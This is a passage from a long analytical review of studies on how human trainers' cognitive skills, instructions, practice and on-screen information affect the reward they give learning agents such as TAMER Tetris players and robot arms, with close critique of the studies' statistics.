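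Zhang and colleagues suggest that trainers in the treasure hunt need good spatial reasoning and have to estimate what the agent will do next. A trainer who can picture where a path leads may approve of a detour that someone else would punish. But predicting movement should matter even more in hide-and-seek, where both characters move, than in the treasure hunt, where the treasure stays still. The theory of behaviour test was nevertheless not a significant predictor in hide-and-seek.

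Mental rotation is also an odd skill to need here, because trainers saw the maze from above and never had to rotate anything. The two tests with puzzle pieces may measure something broader, such as general reasoning ability, concentration or effort. A vocabulary test would have helped, because if it predicted the agents' scores as well as mental rotation did, spatial reasoning would be an unlikely explanation.

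### A correlation of 7.522

GUIDE's headline result is a correlation between people's ranking on the cognitive tests and their agents' performance. Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation coefficient of 7.522 (p = 0.001). A Pearson coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line and always lies between −1 and 1, so 7.522 is impossible. The error appears in both the preprint and the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

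A missing decimal point would make it 0.7522, but that doesn't fit the p-value. With 50 people, a correlation of 0.75 would have a p-value far below 0.001. We can instead work backwards from the p-value, using the standard formula

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where *r* is the correlation, *n* is the number of people and *t* is the test statistic. For 50 people and a two-sided p-value of 0.001, *t* is about 3.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.45. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.65.

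The number 7.522 may be the slope of a regression line, which has no upper limit. CREW's analysis took its coefficients from linear regression on standardised test scores. If so, agents would have scored about 7.5 points more for each standard deviation increase in their trainer's test score. With a correlation of 0.45, that slope implies a standard deviation of about 17 points in the agents' total scores, which is plausible for three games with up to 100 points each. Reading 7.522 as a slope is a guess, though, and the estimate of 0.45 depends on the p-value being right.

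If the correlation is right, its square sets a minimum for ρ, the share of the variation in agents' scores that comes from differences between trainers. The earlier experiments could not provide this minimum. The correlation can, because luck during training can't make an agent's score agree with a test its trainer took beforehand, except by coincidence. With a correlation of 0.45, ρ would be at least 20 percent for these agents. The lower end of the confidence interval would put the minimum at only 4 percent.

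Some of those differences may have lasted only for the day, since people took the tests and trained the agents in one session.

### How much do the other weaknesses matter?

Both papers plot the performance of agents trained by the 15 people with the highest test scores next to the average for all 50. The 15 are part of the 50, which makes the gap look smaller than it is and so works against the papers' conclusion. If the top 15 are ten points above the average for everyone, they are 10/0.7, or about 14 points, above the other 35. The shared data also makes the two curves harder to compare statistically. An appendix to CREW avoids the overlap by plotting the top 25 against the bottom 25.

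CREW compares five cognitive tests and an overall test score with three games and a total game score, which makes 24 correlations. If none of the links were real, about one of the 24 would still be expected to reach significance at the usual 5 percent level. The paper reports seven significant correlations, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. But the seven aren't independent, since three involve the total game score, which includes the treasure hunt, and the rotation and fitting tests are much alike.

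A strict correction for 24 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.002, or a correlation above about 0.42. The overall result in GUIDE would pass. It is also the most credible result, because Zhang and colleagues present the link between higher test scores and better agents as a hypothesis in CREW. The explanations for particular games read more like interpretations made after the results were known.

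The differences between games are especially uncertain. With 50 people, a correlation of 0.30 is significant but one of 0.25 isn't, even though they are almost the same. So reaction time could matter about equally in both maze games and still appear in only one row of the table.

CREW removed unusually high and low test scores before calculating its correlations. It dropped any score more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) above the upper quartile or below the lower one. This rule removes fewer than one score in a hundred from a bell-shaped distribution, but it can remove many more from a lopsided one. Reaction times are usually lopsided because a few people are very slow.

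The rule can also fail badly on a test with six questions. Suppose 40 of the 50 people answer every question correctly. Both quartiles are then a perfect score and the interquartile range is zero, so the rule removes everyone who made a mistake. Something like this may have happened with spatial mapping, which the researchers left out of the correlations because everyone who remained after they removed outliers did equally well. If "equally well" means identical scores, they had removed the only variation that could have shown whether the test predicts anything. The omission matters because spatial mapping resembles the treasure hunt more closely than any of the other tests do.

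**One run per game.** Each person apparently trained one agent per game with each method. A single run contains a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation with the tests. So do the short tests themselves. Suppose that ρ is 0.5, and that two sittings of the same test would have a correlation of 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then correspond to

0.45 / √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.82

between the ability behind the tests and the ability to train an agent. These two reliabilities are invented, since neither paper reports them. The example shows that a modest correlation in noisy data can hide a strong relationship. Choosing the strongest of many correlations has the opposite effect and tends to exaggerate them, and without new data we can't tell which of the two matters more here.

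There appears to be no independent replication so far. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses the same top-15 grouping, but it reuses the feedback that the 50 trainers gave in GUIDE.

### Could a test be used to choose trainers?

Test scores are useful for choosing trainers if they predict results in new people, whatever the reason. If the correlation is 0.45 and test scores and agent scores both follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher test score will train the better agent about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The confidence interval runs from 56 to 72 percent. Under the same assumptions, choosing the top 30 percent of test takers would raise the average agent's score by about half a standard deviation.

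Screening with cognitive tests could be worthwhile for someone who needs a few good trainers and can test many candidates cheaply. It would be a poor way to judge an individual, since many people with low scores would train better agents than some people with high scores. It might also fail with a different agent. In TAMER's Tetris, the trainer has more than a second to judge each placement, so reaction time should matter much less than in hide-and-seek.

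A short trial with the agent might predict training skill better than the six cognitive tests. Ten minutes of training takes little longer than the tests and measures that skill directly. Since ρ is also the correlation between one run and the next, the trial would be the better predictor whenever ρ is above 0.45.

The correlations don't show that improving someone's mental rotation would make them a better trainer. *A Launch Pad for Human-AI Teaming*, a Duke University news article about CREW, claims that skills such as spatial reasoning and rapid decision-making "significantly influence" how well people work with an agent. Boyuan Chen, who leads the Duke laboratory, says there that the results point to possibilities such as improving human abilities through targeted training.

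Both statements assume that the skills cause the better results. Age could produce the same correlations, because younger adults tend to react faster and do better at mental rotation, and may be more used to games like these. Experience with video games could also produce them at any age. The reflex test only required people to click when a colour changed, so it involved no real decision. To support the claim about training, researchers would have to randomly assign people to practise mental rotation or an unrelated skill, then compare the agents they train.

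## Does it matter what trainers are told?

Instructions are much easier to change than a trainer's reaction time or spatial reasoning. The instruction sheets that Knox and Stone published with their 2009 study contain sensible advice, but the study couldn't test whether it helped, because everyone who trained an agent on the same task got similar advice.

Tetris trainers received two suggestions after their first practice period. If they disliked a pattern in the agent's behaviour, they should punish anything related to it. If the agent wasn't doing something they wanted, they could punish more and praise less until the action appeared, then reward it heavily.

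Both suggestions suit TAMER. Punishing several related moves lowers the predictions for the whole pattern, although some good placements lose value too. Once the agent has switched to a good action, rewarding it heavily means that more mistaken punishments are needed to make the agent switch back. In the earlier example, a trainer praises a bad action five times and needs four punishments to undo it. The bad action's prediction ends at about −0.08, so the agent tries the good action, whose prediction is still 0. If the trainer then presses the positive key once, two mistaken punishments will send the agent back to the bad action, compared with four if the trainer presses it four times.

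For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone advised trainers to be consistent, to respond very soon after the action, and not to reward an action they expected but hadn't yet seen. They said more frequent feedback generally helps, up to a point. Trainers drove the car themselves beforehand and were told to notice exactly when it should change direction. Knox and Stone also told them not to settle for a car that merely reached the goal. After training, trainers were to watch 50 episodes at high speed and punish the car if it got stuck.

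This advice covers several ways training can fail, including late presses, inconsistent standards and too little punishment. Agents taught by the five worst trainers still did clearly worse than those taught by the five best, but the advice may have narrowed the gap. Knox and Stone also didn't report how closely people followed it, so some of the weaker trainers may have ignored it.

Some instruction sheets also stated the aim of the task less clearly than others. AI researchers read that they should train the Tetris agent "to your preference", but also that the prize would depend on the total score over ten games. The text for people outside computer science mentioned only moves they approved or disapproved of. Knox and Stone write that they instructed all trainers to aim for the highest score, so the experimenter may have explained this in person. A trainer who missed that explanation could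 have taught the agent a tidy style of play that cleared few lines.

### Teaching an agent or criticising a recording

In the *critique experiment*, the first of their two experiments published in 2012, Knox and colleagues randomly varied whether trainers knew that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback. 27 undergraduates knew this, while another 30 believed they were criticising a recording of a learning agent. The agents in both groups learned from the trainers' keypresses. The researchers excluded four other people for giving no feedback or stopping too early.

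The researchers mostly expected the teachers to give less feedback once the agent played reasonably well, and the critics to keep going and so produce better agents. In that case, getting the best out of trainers might have required deceiving them. The researchers also considered that people who knew they were teaching might instead pay more attention.

Neither prediction came true. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback (p > 0.60) or in how well their agents played in frozen-policy tests (p > 0.33). A non-significant result can simply mean that a study was too small, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

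Bayes factor = P(data | no difference) / P(data | some difference)

The Bayes factors were 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for the agents' final performance. The performance data were 4.28 times as probable if the groups did not differ as if they did. For someone who initially gave "no difference" a 50 percent probability, these data raise it to 81 percent (4.28/5.28). A starting probability of 20 percent rises to about 52 percent.

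The result also depends on how "some difference" is defined. Knox and colleagues used a common default, which assumes a 50% chance that the true difference exceeds one standard deviation. That is a very large effect to expect from telling people that an agent is a recording, and assuming it made the hypothesis of no difference look better by comparison. With 57 people, this method gives a factor of only about 5.0 even when the two averages are identical.

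Working backwards from 4.28 gives a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between the groups' agents, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.53 on either side. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but one of half a standard deviation is still possible. It is also hard to tell from averages how many agents failed. If 30 percent failed in each group, an experiment of this size could measure the difference in failure rates only to within about 24 percentage points.

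Both groups gave more positive than negative reward. As far as the critics knew, they had no learner to encourage, so encouragement can't be the only reason for reward positivity.

Ho and colleagues got a more precise result by changing the labels on a feedback scale. They split 80 people evenly between a scale from a shock to a biscuit and one from a harsh scolding to strong praise. The average ratings differed by about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.32), and the confidence interval rules out a difference much above 0.09. With the first scale, 36 of the 40 people gave feedback containing at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would want to repeat, as did 35 of the 40 with the second. However, no dog learned from these ratings.

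*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) varied a belief much like the one in the critique experiment. Some people were told that their feedback on a face-detection system would update it, and others that their feedback would only be saved for quality control. But the study measured people's trust in the system and how accurate they thought it was, so it doesn't show which group would have taught the system better.

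### Asking for feedback only when it is needed

Trainers in the critique experiment responded to a large share of placements, which left little room to raise the rate in the feedback-frequency experiment. Knox and colleagues therefore changed the instructions. They had asked people in the critique experiment to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, but they asked people in the feedback-frequency experiment to press it "if you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish the agent.

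After the wording changed, people training an ordinary greedy agent gave feedback less often than the teachers in the critique experiment. Knox and colleagues concluded that the new wording had worked. It probably had, since they chose it for this purpose and the rate moved in the expected direction.

This evidence is still weaker than a randomised comparison of the two wordings within one experiment, where only the wording and chance could make the groups differ. Here, each wording was used in a separate experiment, and the people who joined each one may have differed in motivation, gaming experience or how busy they were that week. Other parts of their instructions differed too. Even the key sentence changed in two ways, because it no longer asked for a verdict on each move and it now asked for feedback only when necessary.

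The lower rate of feedback didn't obviously harm the agents. The 27 teachers may well be the 27 ordinary Tetris trainers in Knox and Stone's later count. If so, the failure rate was 30 percent under the old wording and at most 16 percent under the new one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

The wording may also change what silence means. When a trainer has been told to judge every good or bad move, silence is missing feedback, but a trainer told to respond only when necessary may be silent because the agent is doing well. TAMER ignores silence either way, but an algorithm that interprets it, such as I-SABL, would have to learn a different meaning for each trainer.

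### Telling trainers how the agent will read their silence

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested instructions about silence more directly. Its 26 participants watched videos of Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. Pac-Man paused after each action, and participants pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one.

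Everyone judged two videos without any guidance about silence. The researchers then gave half of them each of these instructions:

- **Silence means good.** Press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "correct" only when sure that it took the best action.
- **Silence means bad.** Press "correct" when Pac-Man does reasonably well, and "bad" only for a serious mistake.

People then judged mirror images of the same two videos, which made it harder to notice that they were seeing the same games again.

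Afterwards, agents learned to play from the game's own score with help from these judgements. For each action in each situation, the software subtracted the number of "bad" presses from the number of "correct" ones to get *d*. It then estimated the chance that the action was good as

0.7^*d* / (0.7^*d* + 0.3^*d*)

The 0.7 is the assumed share of judgments that people get right. One "correct" press puts the chance that an action is right at 70 percent, two put it at 84 percent, one "bad" press puts it at 30 percent, and silence leaves it at 50 percent. The agent combined this estimate with what it had learned from the score. Each figure below is the average score over 1,000 games of learning, so both fast learning and good final play raise it.

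| Source of the judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no guidance about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant "good" removed about 40 percent of the benefit of human judgements on the first board and 70 percent on the second. Telling them that it meant "bad" made little difference.

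The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as bad, including moves that would also have won. People told that silence meant "good" had similar instructions: they were supposed to press "bad" for anything short of the best move. Their judgements were about as useful as the simulated teacher's. The harm may therefore have come from the stricter standard rather than from the meaning of silence, since the experiment changed both at once.

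The published confidence intervals make the difference look more certain than it is. The researchers ran 30 rounds of learning on each person's judgements and counted every round as a separate observation, so each group of 13 people produced 390 observations. A rough correction, assuming that chance made the results vary as much as they did without a teacher, puts the two groups a little over two standard errors apart on each board. The wording probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

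Cederborg and colleagues placed each new person in whichever group would keep the two groups most alike in playing skill, amount of feedback and amount of positive feedback, rather than assigning people at random. This balances those three things but not necessarily others. The special instructions always came after the general ones, so practice or boredom could have affected comparisons with the earlier videos, though not the comparison between the two groups.

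The videos were recorded, so people's judgements couldn't change what they saw next. With live reward, a harmful instruction could do more damage by producing a weak agent that is harder to teach. But the trainer might also see the problem and ignore the instruction.

The agents learned best when the software counted silence as "good", even if people had been told it meant "bad". This doesn't show that people ignored the instruction. The recorded actions were better than random, so an agent that assumed every action in the videos was good also did better than one that assumed they were all bad.

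### Understanding the instructions is not enough

Chuang and colleagues required people to answer every question correctly on a long quiz about the instructions before teaching virtual dogs. Even so, only about half of the dogs of the easiest type to teach learned the task. Some people may still have misunderstood the goal. In 203 of 2,247 cases, a dog learned the task in fewer steps than an ideal teacher needs on average, and the researchers excluded these cases because the teacher had probably misunderstood the task and succeeded by luck. For example, someone who punished every step could succeed by luck in four steps.

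No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied the instructions given to people who provide live reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) contains a suitable design, although it studies a different kind of feedback, in which people watch two examples of behaviour and choose the better one. In one experiment, all participants received the same training, and only the wording of the question differed. One version encouraged people to compare the reward collected in each example, another encouraged them to compare how far each fell short of the best possible behaviour, and a third was neutral. A live-reward experiment could keep the practice the same and change a single sentence of advice. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes a much larger intervention, guided practice with corrections.

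## Can people be trained to give better rewards?

Following advice while an agent keeps moving takes skill, which people usually build through practice. In 2009, Knox and Stone instructed their Mountain Car trainers to expect to improve over the three runs and not to get frustrated.

Knox and Stone did not report a run-by-run comparison, so we can't tell whether the trainers improved. Each of the three runs started with a fresh agent, so comparing them would have shown how much practice helped, luck aside. The reported trainers had all practised, so their results may also overstate how well a complete beginner would do.

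The virtual-dog experiment by Chuang and colleagues could answer the question much more precisely. It had about 750 people, enough to detect a change of about five percentage points in the success rate between everyone's first dog and their third. But the published analysis doesn't separate the dogs by order.

### Practice without corrections

The best evidence on unaided practice comes from people who taught by demonstration. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) asked 32 people with no robotics background to teach a simulated robot arm to move to a target. The software placed the arm in a series of positions, and the person drew an arrow showing how to push it from each one. Everyone saw the robot replay what it had learned. During eight practice rounds, a randomly chosen group also saw the ideal arrow next to their own after each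 demonstration, while the control group practised without it.

The researchers measured the difference between the controller the robot learned and the correct one. In the control group, this error changed by an average of 0.025 over the eight rounds. For comparison, the corrected group's error started at about 2.9. If the two groups were the same size, the 95 percent confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than about a tenth in the control group.

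A second experiment, with 32 new people and a physical arm, gave a less clear result. The control group's error fell by 1.54 on average, from a starting level of probably about 6. But people varied so much that the true effect of practice could be anything from a slight increase in error to a fall of more than half. In a later test on the same skill, the average fall was only 0.35.

Most people in the control group changed the direction of their arrows but not the length. The replay showed them that the robot had missed, but not what to change. Someone training a Tetris agent has a similar problem, because a bad game doesn't show which keypresses caused it. But the agent's behaviour can change within a few presses, so trainers may learn more from practising with live reward than the control group did from practising demonstrations.

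### Showing people the ideal reward

*Training People to Reward Robots* tested corrections with reward instead of demonstrations. Twenty novices taught a small robot arm to move its gripper to a target point on a flat surface. The software showed each person eight state-action pairs, each a gripper position and a possible next step. The person rated each pair with a slider, with no time limit.

The researchers had already chosen the correct reward for every pair:

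reward = −0.01 × (d² + s²)

Here d is the gripper's distance from the target and s is the length of the step, both in millimetres. A gripper that is 30 mm away and takes a 20 mm step should receive −0.01 × (900 + 400) = −13. The penalty for long steps encourages smooth movement and protects the robot.

The direction of a step doesn't affect its immediate reward. A 20 mm step earns −13 whether it goes straight towards the target or directly away from it. The robot can still learn to approach the target because it adds up future rewards, and a step in the right direction leads to smaller penalties later.

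After rating eight pairs for this skill and eight for a new one, all 20 people did five exercises on the first skill. A randomly chosen half saw a blue bar with the ideal reward next to their own red one. The exercises introduced one part of the formula at a time:

1. Steps of equal length towards the target, from positions equally far away, all deserve the same reward.
2. Changing only the direction of a step leaves the reward the same.
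3. With the step held constant, a greater distance from the target deserves a larger penalty.
4. At the greatest distance, a longer step deserves a larger penalty. The last step in this exercise reaches the target in one go but earns −100, the lowest reward.
5. People rate randomly chosen pairs without being told a rule.

Both groups then repeated the two tests without corrections.

### Why accurate ratings help the robot

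The robot's learning algorithm, least-squares policy iteration, estimates the long-term value of each step. It uses a linear model with eight features, such as the square of a coordinate. Under a given policy, the value of a pair should equal its reward plus the discounted value of whatever the robot does next. Each rating therefore supplies one equation:

w · (ψ − γψ′) = j

In this equation, w is the list of weights, ψ the features of the rated pair, ψ′ the features of the next position and step, γ the discount factor, and j the person's rating. Eight ratings give eight equations for eight unknown weights. The algorithm solves them, switches to the steps with the highest estimated value, and repeats until the weights settle.

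For a given policy, solving the equations means multiplying the list of ratings by a fixed matrix M. If w* and j* are the ideal weights and ratings, then

w − w* = M(j − j*), and so ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖M‖ × ‖j − j*‖

The double bars measure the overall size of a list or matrix, so ratings close to the ideal produce weights close to the ideal. This argument only sets an upper limit on the error in the weights, although the researchers describe the two errors as proportional. Large rating errors can be harmless. If someone makes every penalty three times too big, all the weights triple and the robot still chooses the same steps. Uneven errors are more dangerous, and with only eight ratings for eight weights, the algorithm has no extra ratings to average them out.

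### What the training changed

The researchers measured the total error in each person's eight ratings. They also compared the paths of a robot taught with those ratings to the paths of one taught with ideal rewards, using 100 starting positions and one second of movement. Finally, they added up the true penalties along the paths. The group that saw the ideal rewards improved as follows:

| Measure | Practised skill | New skill |
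|---|---|---|
| Error in the ratings | Down 83% (p = 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴) | Down 64% (p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁹) |
| Error in the robot's path | Down 89% (p = 0.013) | Down 70% (p = 0.27) |
| Penalties along the path | Down 98% (p = 0.006) | Down 91% (p = 0.16) |

The control group did not improve significantly on any measure, though the researchers report no direct test of whether the two groups' changes differed.

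The two tiny p-values can't come from comparing ten people, because a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes from before to after, can't give a p-value below about 0.002 with ten pairs of scores. The researchers probably treated all 80 ratings as independent, although one person's ratings tend to share the same mistakes. The p-values for the robot's path and penalties are possible with ten people.

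The ratings may have improved partly because people learned the scale. The correct rating was about −16 for an average test pair and −49 for the worst possible one, which people could hardly have guessed before the exercises. But using the wrong scale consistently doesn't change the robot's path, so the 89 percent fall in path error suggests that people also got better at rating the pairs relative to one another. This is good evidence that corrections can quickly improve people's rewards on a task they have practised, at least straight after the training.

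For the new skill, the robot had to reach a line instead of a point. The abstract attributes the 70 percent fall in path error to the training but omits that the fall was not statistically significant. A few people whose first robots went far off course could produce a large average fall even if the others barely improved.

The researchers suggest that the path measures were less sensitive here because several policies can earn the same total reward. This could explain the unclear result for path error, but not the one for penalties, since policies with the same total reward get the same penalty score. The small number of participants is a simpler explanation.

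The new skill was also very similar to the old one. Its ideal reward used the same formula, with distance to the line instead of the point, and the line passed through the old target. The penalty for long steps didn't change, and it made up two-thirds of the ideal penalty on average for randomly chosen test pairs. Someone who kept using the old formula would have been wrong by only about 4 points per rating. The lower error in the ratings therefore doesn't show that people had worked out how to reward a new task.

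### Lessons from demonstrations, examples and comparisons

Larger experiments on demonstrations give better evidence that people keep what they learn. In the 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, the corrected group's error in simulation was 69 percent lower by the last practice round, 51 percent lower after the corrections stopped, and 50 percent lower on a new skill. With the physical arm, error fell by 88 percent during practice and was still about 76 percent lower after the corrections stopped, a figure implied by the published changes. On a new skill, it was 77 percent lower.

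The 78.83 percent improvement reported in the abstract is the average of the two results from the last practice round, when people were still receiving corrections. The later tests are a better measure of what people had learned, although they also took place soon after practice.

In an earlier experiment with more puzzling results, Aoyama and Howard (2021, *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*) asked 32 people to choose two informative examples for teaching a simulated pendulum. In one session, half of them received a score out of 100 for each pair of examples and could try again as often as they liked. Their choices improved while they could see the score (p = 0.009). After the scores stopped, their choices showed almost no improvement for the skill they had practised, but did improve for a different skill (p = 0.029).

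The score depended only on how well the two examples complemented each other, so the best pairs were the same for both skills. If people had learned what makes a good pair, they should have improved on both. One of the two results may therefore be due to chance, and the experiment is weak evidence for either lasting improvement or transfer.

Written instructions can help people teach even without practice. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) asked 160 people to teach a virtual robot a category of cartoon faces, such as angry ones, by showing it examples. Half received step-by-step instructions based on the best possible teaching method. They started with one face from the category, changed every feature that didn't matter, and then changed the important features one at a time to produce faces outside the category.

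Of the 80 people with instructions, 41 gave the robot enough information to identify the category exactly, compared with 17 of the 80 without. But only 17 of the people with instructions followed them perfectly, though 57 said they had no problems with them. Some had evidently made mistakes without noticing, and corrections could help them. Each person taught only one category, so the experiment can't show whether they would remember the method or use it again without the instructions.

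Training people to follow a rule may transfer better to new tasks when the rule is easy to apply. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people learned a rule for choosing the better of two short examples of behaviour and practised it with feedback. One group of ten added up the reward in each example, and another judged how far each fell short of the best possible behaviour. Both groups followed their rule more closely than a control group on the task they had practised. In a repeat of the experiment that tested people on a new task with different rewards, only the adding-up rule carried over.

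The researchers suspect that learning the harder rule and then starting a new task tired people out. People who learned that rule also reported more trouble focusing. But following a rule more closely didn't always help the algorithm. On the original task, it learned comparatively poorly from the people who had practised adding up rewards.

### Would the training help with live keypresses?

Teaching was much easier in the arm experiment than it is in live training. Everyone rated a fixed set of pairs, so an early mistake couldn't change what they saw next. They had no time pressure, and it was always clear which pair a rating was about. Better ratings under these conditions don't show that someone can judge a Mountain Car action and press a key within 0.6 seconds.

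The habits people learned could even be harmful with TAMER. Suppose the gripper is 30 mm from its target and can either stay still or move 20 mm closer. Staying still earns −9 and moving earns −13. A learner that looks ahead three time steps would move, because moving once and then staying still earns −13 − 1 − 1 = −15 in total, while staying still throughout earns −27. TAMER considers only the immediate reward, so a TAMER agent that learned these ideal rewards perfectly would never move. To train people for TAMER, a researcher would have to correct them towards rewards that rank the available actions by how good they are.

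What counts as correct live feedback may depend on the learning algorithm. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people rate the same action more favourably when the agent has been behaving badly. Correcting trainers towards a fixed value for each action could reduce this tendency. That should help with TAMER, which treats each signal as a lasting label for the action, but it could hurt with an algorithm designed for trainers whose standards change as the agent improves.

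For some learners, the correct reward depends on what the agent already knows. In the virtual-dog task, the best response to a move towards the door is punishment early on and reward later. Chuang and colleagues used a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm to calculate the ideal reward at each moment from the dog's position, action and current preferences. They used the results only as a benchmark for human performance, but the same calculation could be used to correct trainers after every response. It requires full knowledge of how the agent learns, and would be much harder for Tetris than for a dog on four tiles.

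No published experiment appears to have corrected people's rewards during practice and then tested them with live keypresses on a new agent.

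## Can what the agent shows people draw better feedback from them?

A person training a TAMER agent normally sees only its moves. The screen doesn't show which situations the agent has had no feedback on, or whether its play has improved. In 2013, Li and colleagues tested whether adding this information would make people teach more and better. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) analysed the same experiment in more depth in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*.

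The researchers recruited 70 people aged 19 to 63 to train a Tetris agent online, as often as they liked, for seven days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the screen. They later excluded 19 people who never started or who trained more than one agent because they returned under the wrong ID. That left 16 people with the ordinary screen, 16 with a graph of the agent's performance and 19 with a graph of its uncertainty.

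The performance graph had one bar per game, showing the number of lines cleared. The uncertainty graph had one bar per placement, which was taller when the current board was unlike the boards that had already received feedback. The software found the three most similar of those boards and calculated

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁ is the distance to the most similar board, measured across the 46 features, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. The learning algorithm didn't use U, so unlike the deliberately bad moves in the feedback-frequency experiment, the graph could affect the agent only by changing what the trainer did.

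A keypress shrinks the bar immediately, because the current board now counts as a board with feedback, and its distance from itself is zero. If the three distances are 100, 120 and 140 before the keypress, the uncertainty falls from 112 to 48. With this formula, any feedback cuts the bar by at least 55 percent, even praise for a bad move.

### More feedback, but not clearly better agents

| Measure | Ordinary screen | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
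|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Baseline | 220% more (p < 0.02) | 128% more (p = 0.05) |
| Placements during training | Baseline | 565% more (p < 0.01) | 274% more (p = 0.076) |
| Keypresses | Baseline | 165% more (p = 0.03) | 390% more (p < 0.02) |
| Lines per game in the final test | 926.5 | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

The percentages come from the 2013 paper. The 2015 paper gives the first as "2.2 times more", so the true multiple could be 2.2 or 3.2, and the others are uncertain in the same way. Under either reading, both graphs drew much more feedback.

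Li and colleagues explain this with the management saying "you get what you measure", meaning that people try to improve whatever number they see. Trainers with the performance graph had a record to beat, which takes many games, while trainers with the uncertainty graph had a bar they could shrink with every key press. The totals fit this explanation. If the percentages are taken literally, people with the performance graph pressed keys only about 40 percent as often per placement as people with the ordinary screen, while people with the uncertainty graph pressed about 30 percent more often. But no group saw a moving graph of something irrelevant, so part of the increase may have come from having more to look at.

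The effect on the agents is much less certain. The abstract of the 2015 paper says performance information improved the agents, but neither difference in the final test was statistically significant. The p-values are one-sided, and two-sided ones would be about 0.5.

The p-values imply that the experiment could detect only large differences. A gap of 315 lines with a one-sided p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 500 lines. The 95 percent confidence interval for the performance graph therefore runs from about 700 lines worse than the ordinary screen to 1,300 lines better. For the uncertainty graph, it runs from about 1,100 lines worse to 500 better. Reliably detecting a true gap of 315 lines would require around 320 people per group.

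Li and colleagues also point out that the performance group stayed ahead and the uncertainty group stayed behind in tests of agents saved throughout training. This adds little evidence, because the tests followed the same agents, and a few strong ones could have kept their group ahead the whole time.

The large amount of feedback achieved little, perhaps because much of it came late. The agents made all their visible progress in roughly the first 600 placements, but trainers with either graph continued for much longer. After those placements, the agents may already have learned most of what their linear model could represent.

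### Were people pressing keys to shrink the bar?

Li and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty graph distracted trainers from the game. To look for signs of this, they reduced the board features to two dimensions. The first mostly reflected the pile's height and number of holes, and the second showed whether the pile was higher in the middle or at the edges. After the early stage of training, people who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a wider range of boards than those who saw the performance graph, including many boards with a hump in the middle. Within the uncertainty group, trainers whose feedback was concentrated on a narrower range of boards had better agents.

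This pattern has other possible explanations. The uncertainty group gave far more feedback, and a larger set of points usually covers a wider area. Weak agents may also produce more misshapen boards for their trainers to comment on, so the poor play may have caused the scattered feedback.

A simulation tested the idea more directly. The researchers took the records of the 16 people with the ordinary screen, replaced a fixed share of their silences with random praise or punishment, and trained new agents on the altered records. The more silences they replaced, the worse the agents played. When they replaced 25 percent, the agents closely matched the real uncertainty group in final score and average uncertainty.

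Because scores fell steadily as the share rose, some share was bound to match the lower score. The same share also matched the average uncertainty, which is better evidence. The match over the course of training was weaker. After the first 400 placements, replacing half the silences fitted the uncertainty group's bars better, but replacing half from the start made the final agents much too weak. Li and colleagues infer that people became more distracted once their agents stopped improving. The real difference in scores may still have been luck, so the simulation shows only that distraction could do this much damage.

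The simulation does give a reason to let trainers stay silent, since a person who has no opinion about a move but is pressured to respond may teach the agent something false.

Some people may be more susceptible to this pressure than others. Of the 38 trainers who completed a personality questionnaire, those in the uncertainty group with higher empathy scores trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). The researchers had expected the opposite. Empathetic trainers might have tried to relieve the agent's apparent confusion by responding to everything. However, the correlation is based on about 13 people and is one of 24 the researchers calculated. Competitiveness didn't predict training behaviour or agent performance in any group.

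### Did the graphs bring trainers closer together?

Neither paper reports how much the agents' scores varied within each group. The p-values imply a standard deviation of about 1,400 lines across the ordinary and performance groups, and about 1,200 across the ordinary and uncertainty groups. Both are larger than the average scores, and since no agent can clear fewer than zero lines, a few very strong agents probably account for much of each average.

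The published degrees of freedom also show that neither graph significantly changed the spread of the agents' final scores. Before comparing two averages, the researchers checked whether the spreads differed significantly and, if they did, used a different version of the t-test. For the final scores, they used the equal-spread version. With groups this small, however, a graph would have had to cut the standard deviation by more than a third for the difference to be significant.

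For training time and feedback, the degrees of freedom suggest the unequal-spread version of the test, so the amount of variation between people differed significantly across groups. This is probably because some people with the graphs trained for far longer than anyone else. One agent was trained for about 20,000 placements. The graphs therefore probably made trainers differ more in how much they taught, but it is unknown whether they made the resulting agents more alike.

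### Comparing agents on Facebook

The next study let people compare their agents with other people's. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, had 85 people train Tetris agents through a Facebook app with one of four screens:

- **Control.** The ordinary TAMER screen.
- **Performance.** The agent's own past results.
- **Passive social.** The agent's past results and a leaderboard comparing it with the agents of Facebook friends and all other users.
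- **Active social.** The same leaderboard, plus Facebook notifications about the agent's standing, which reached people while they were away from the app.

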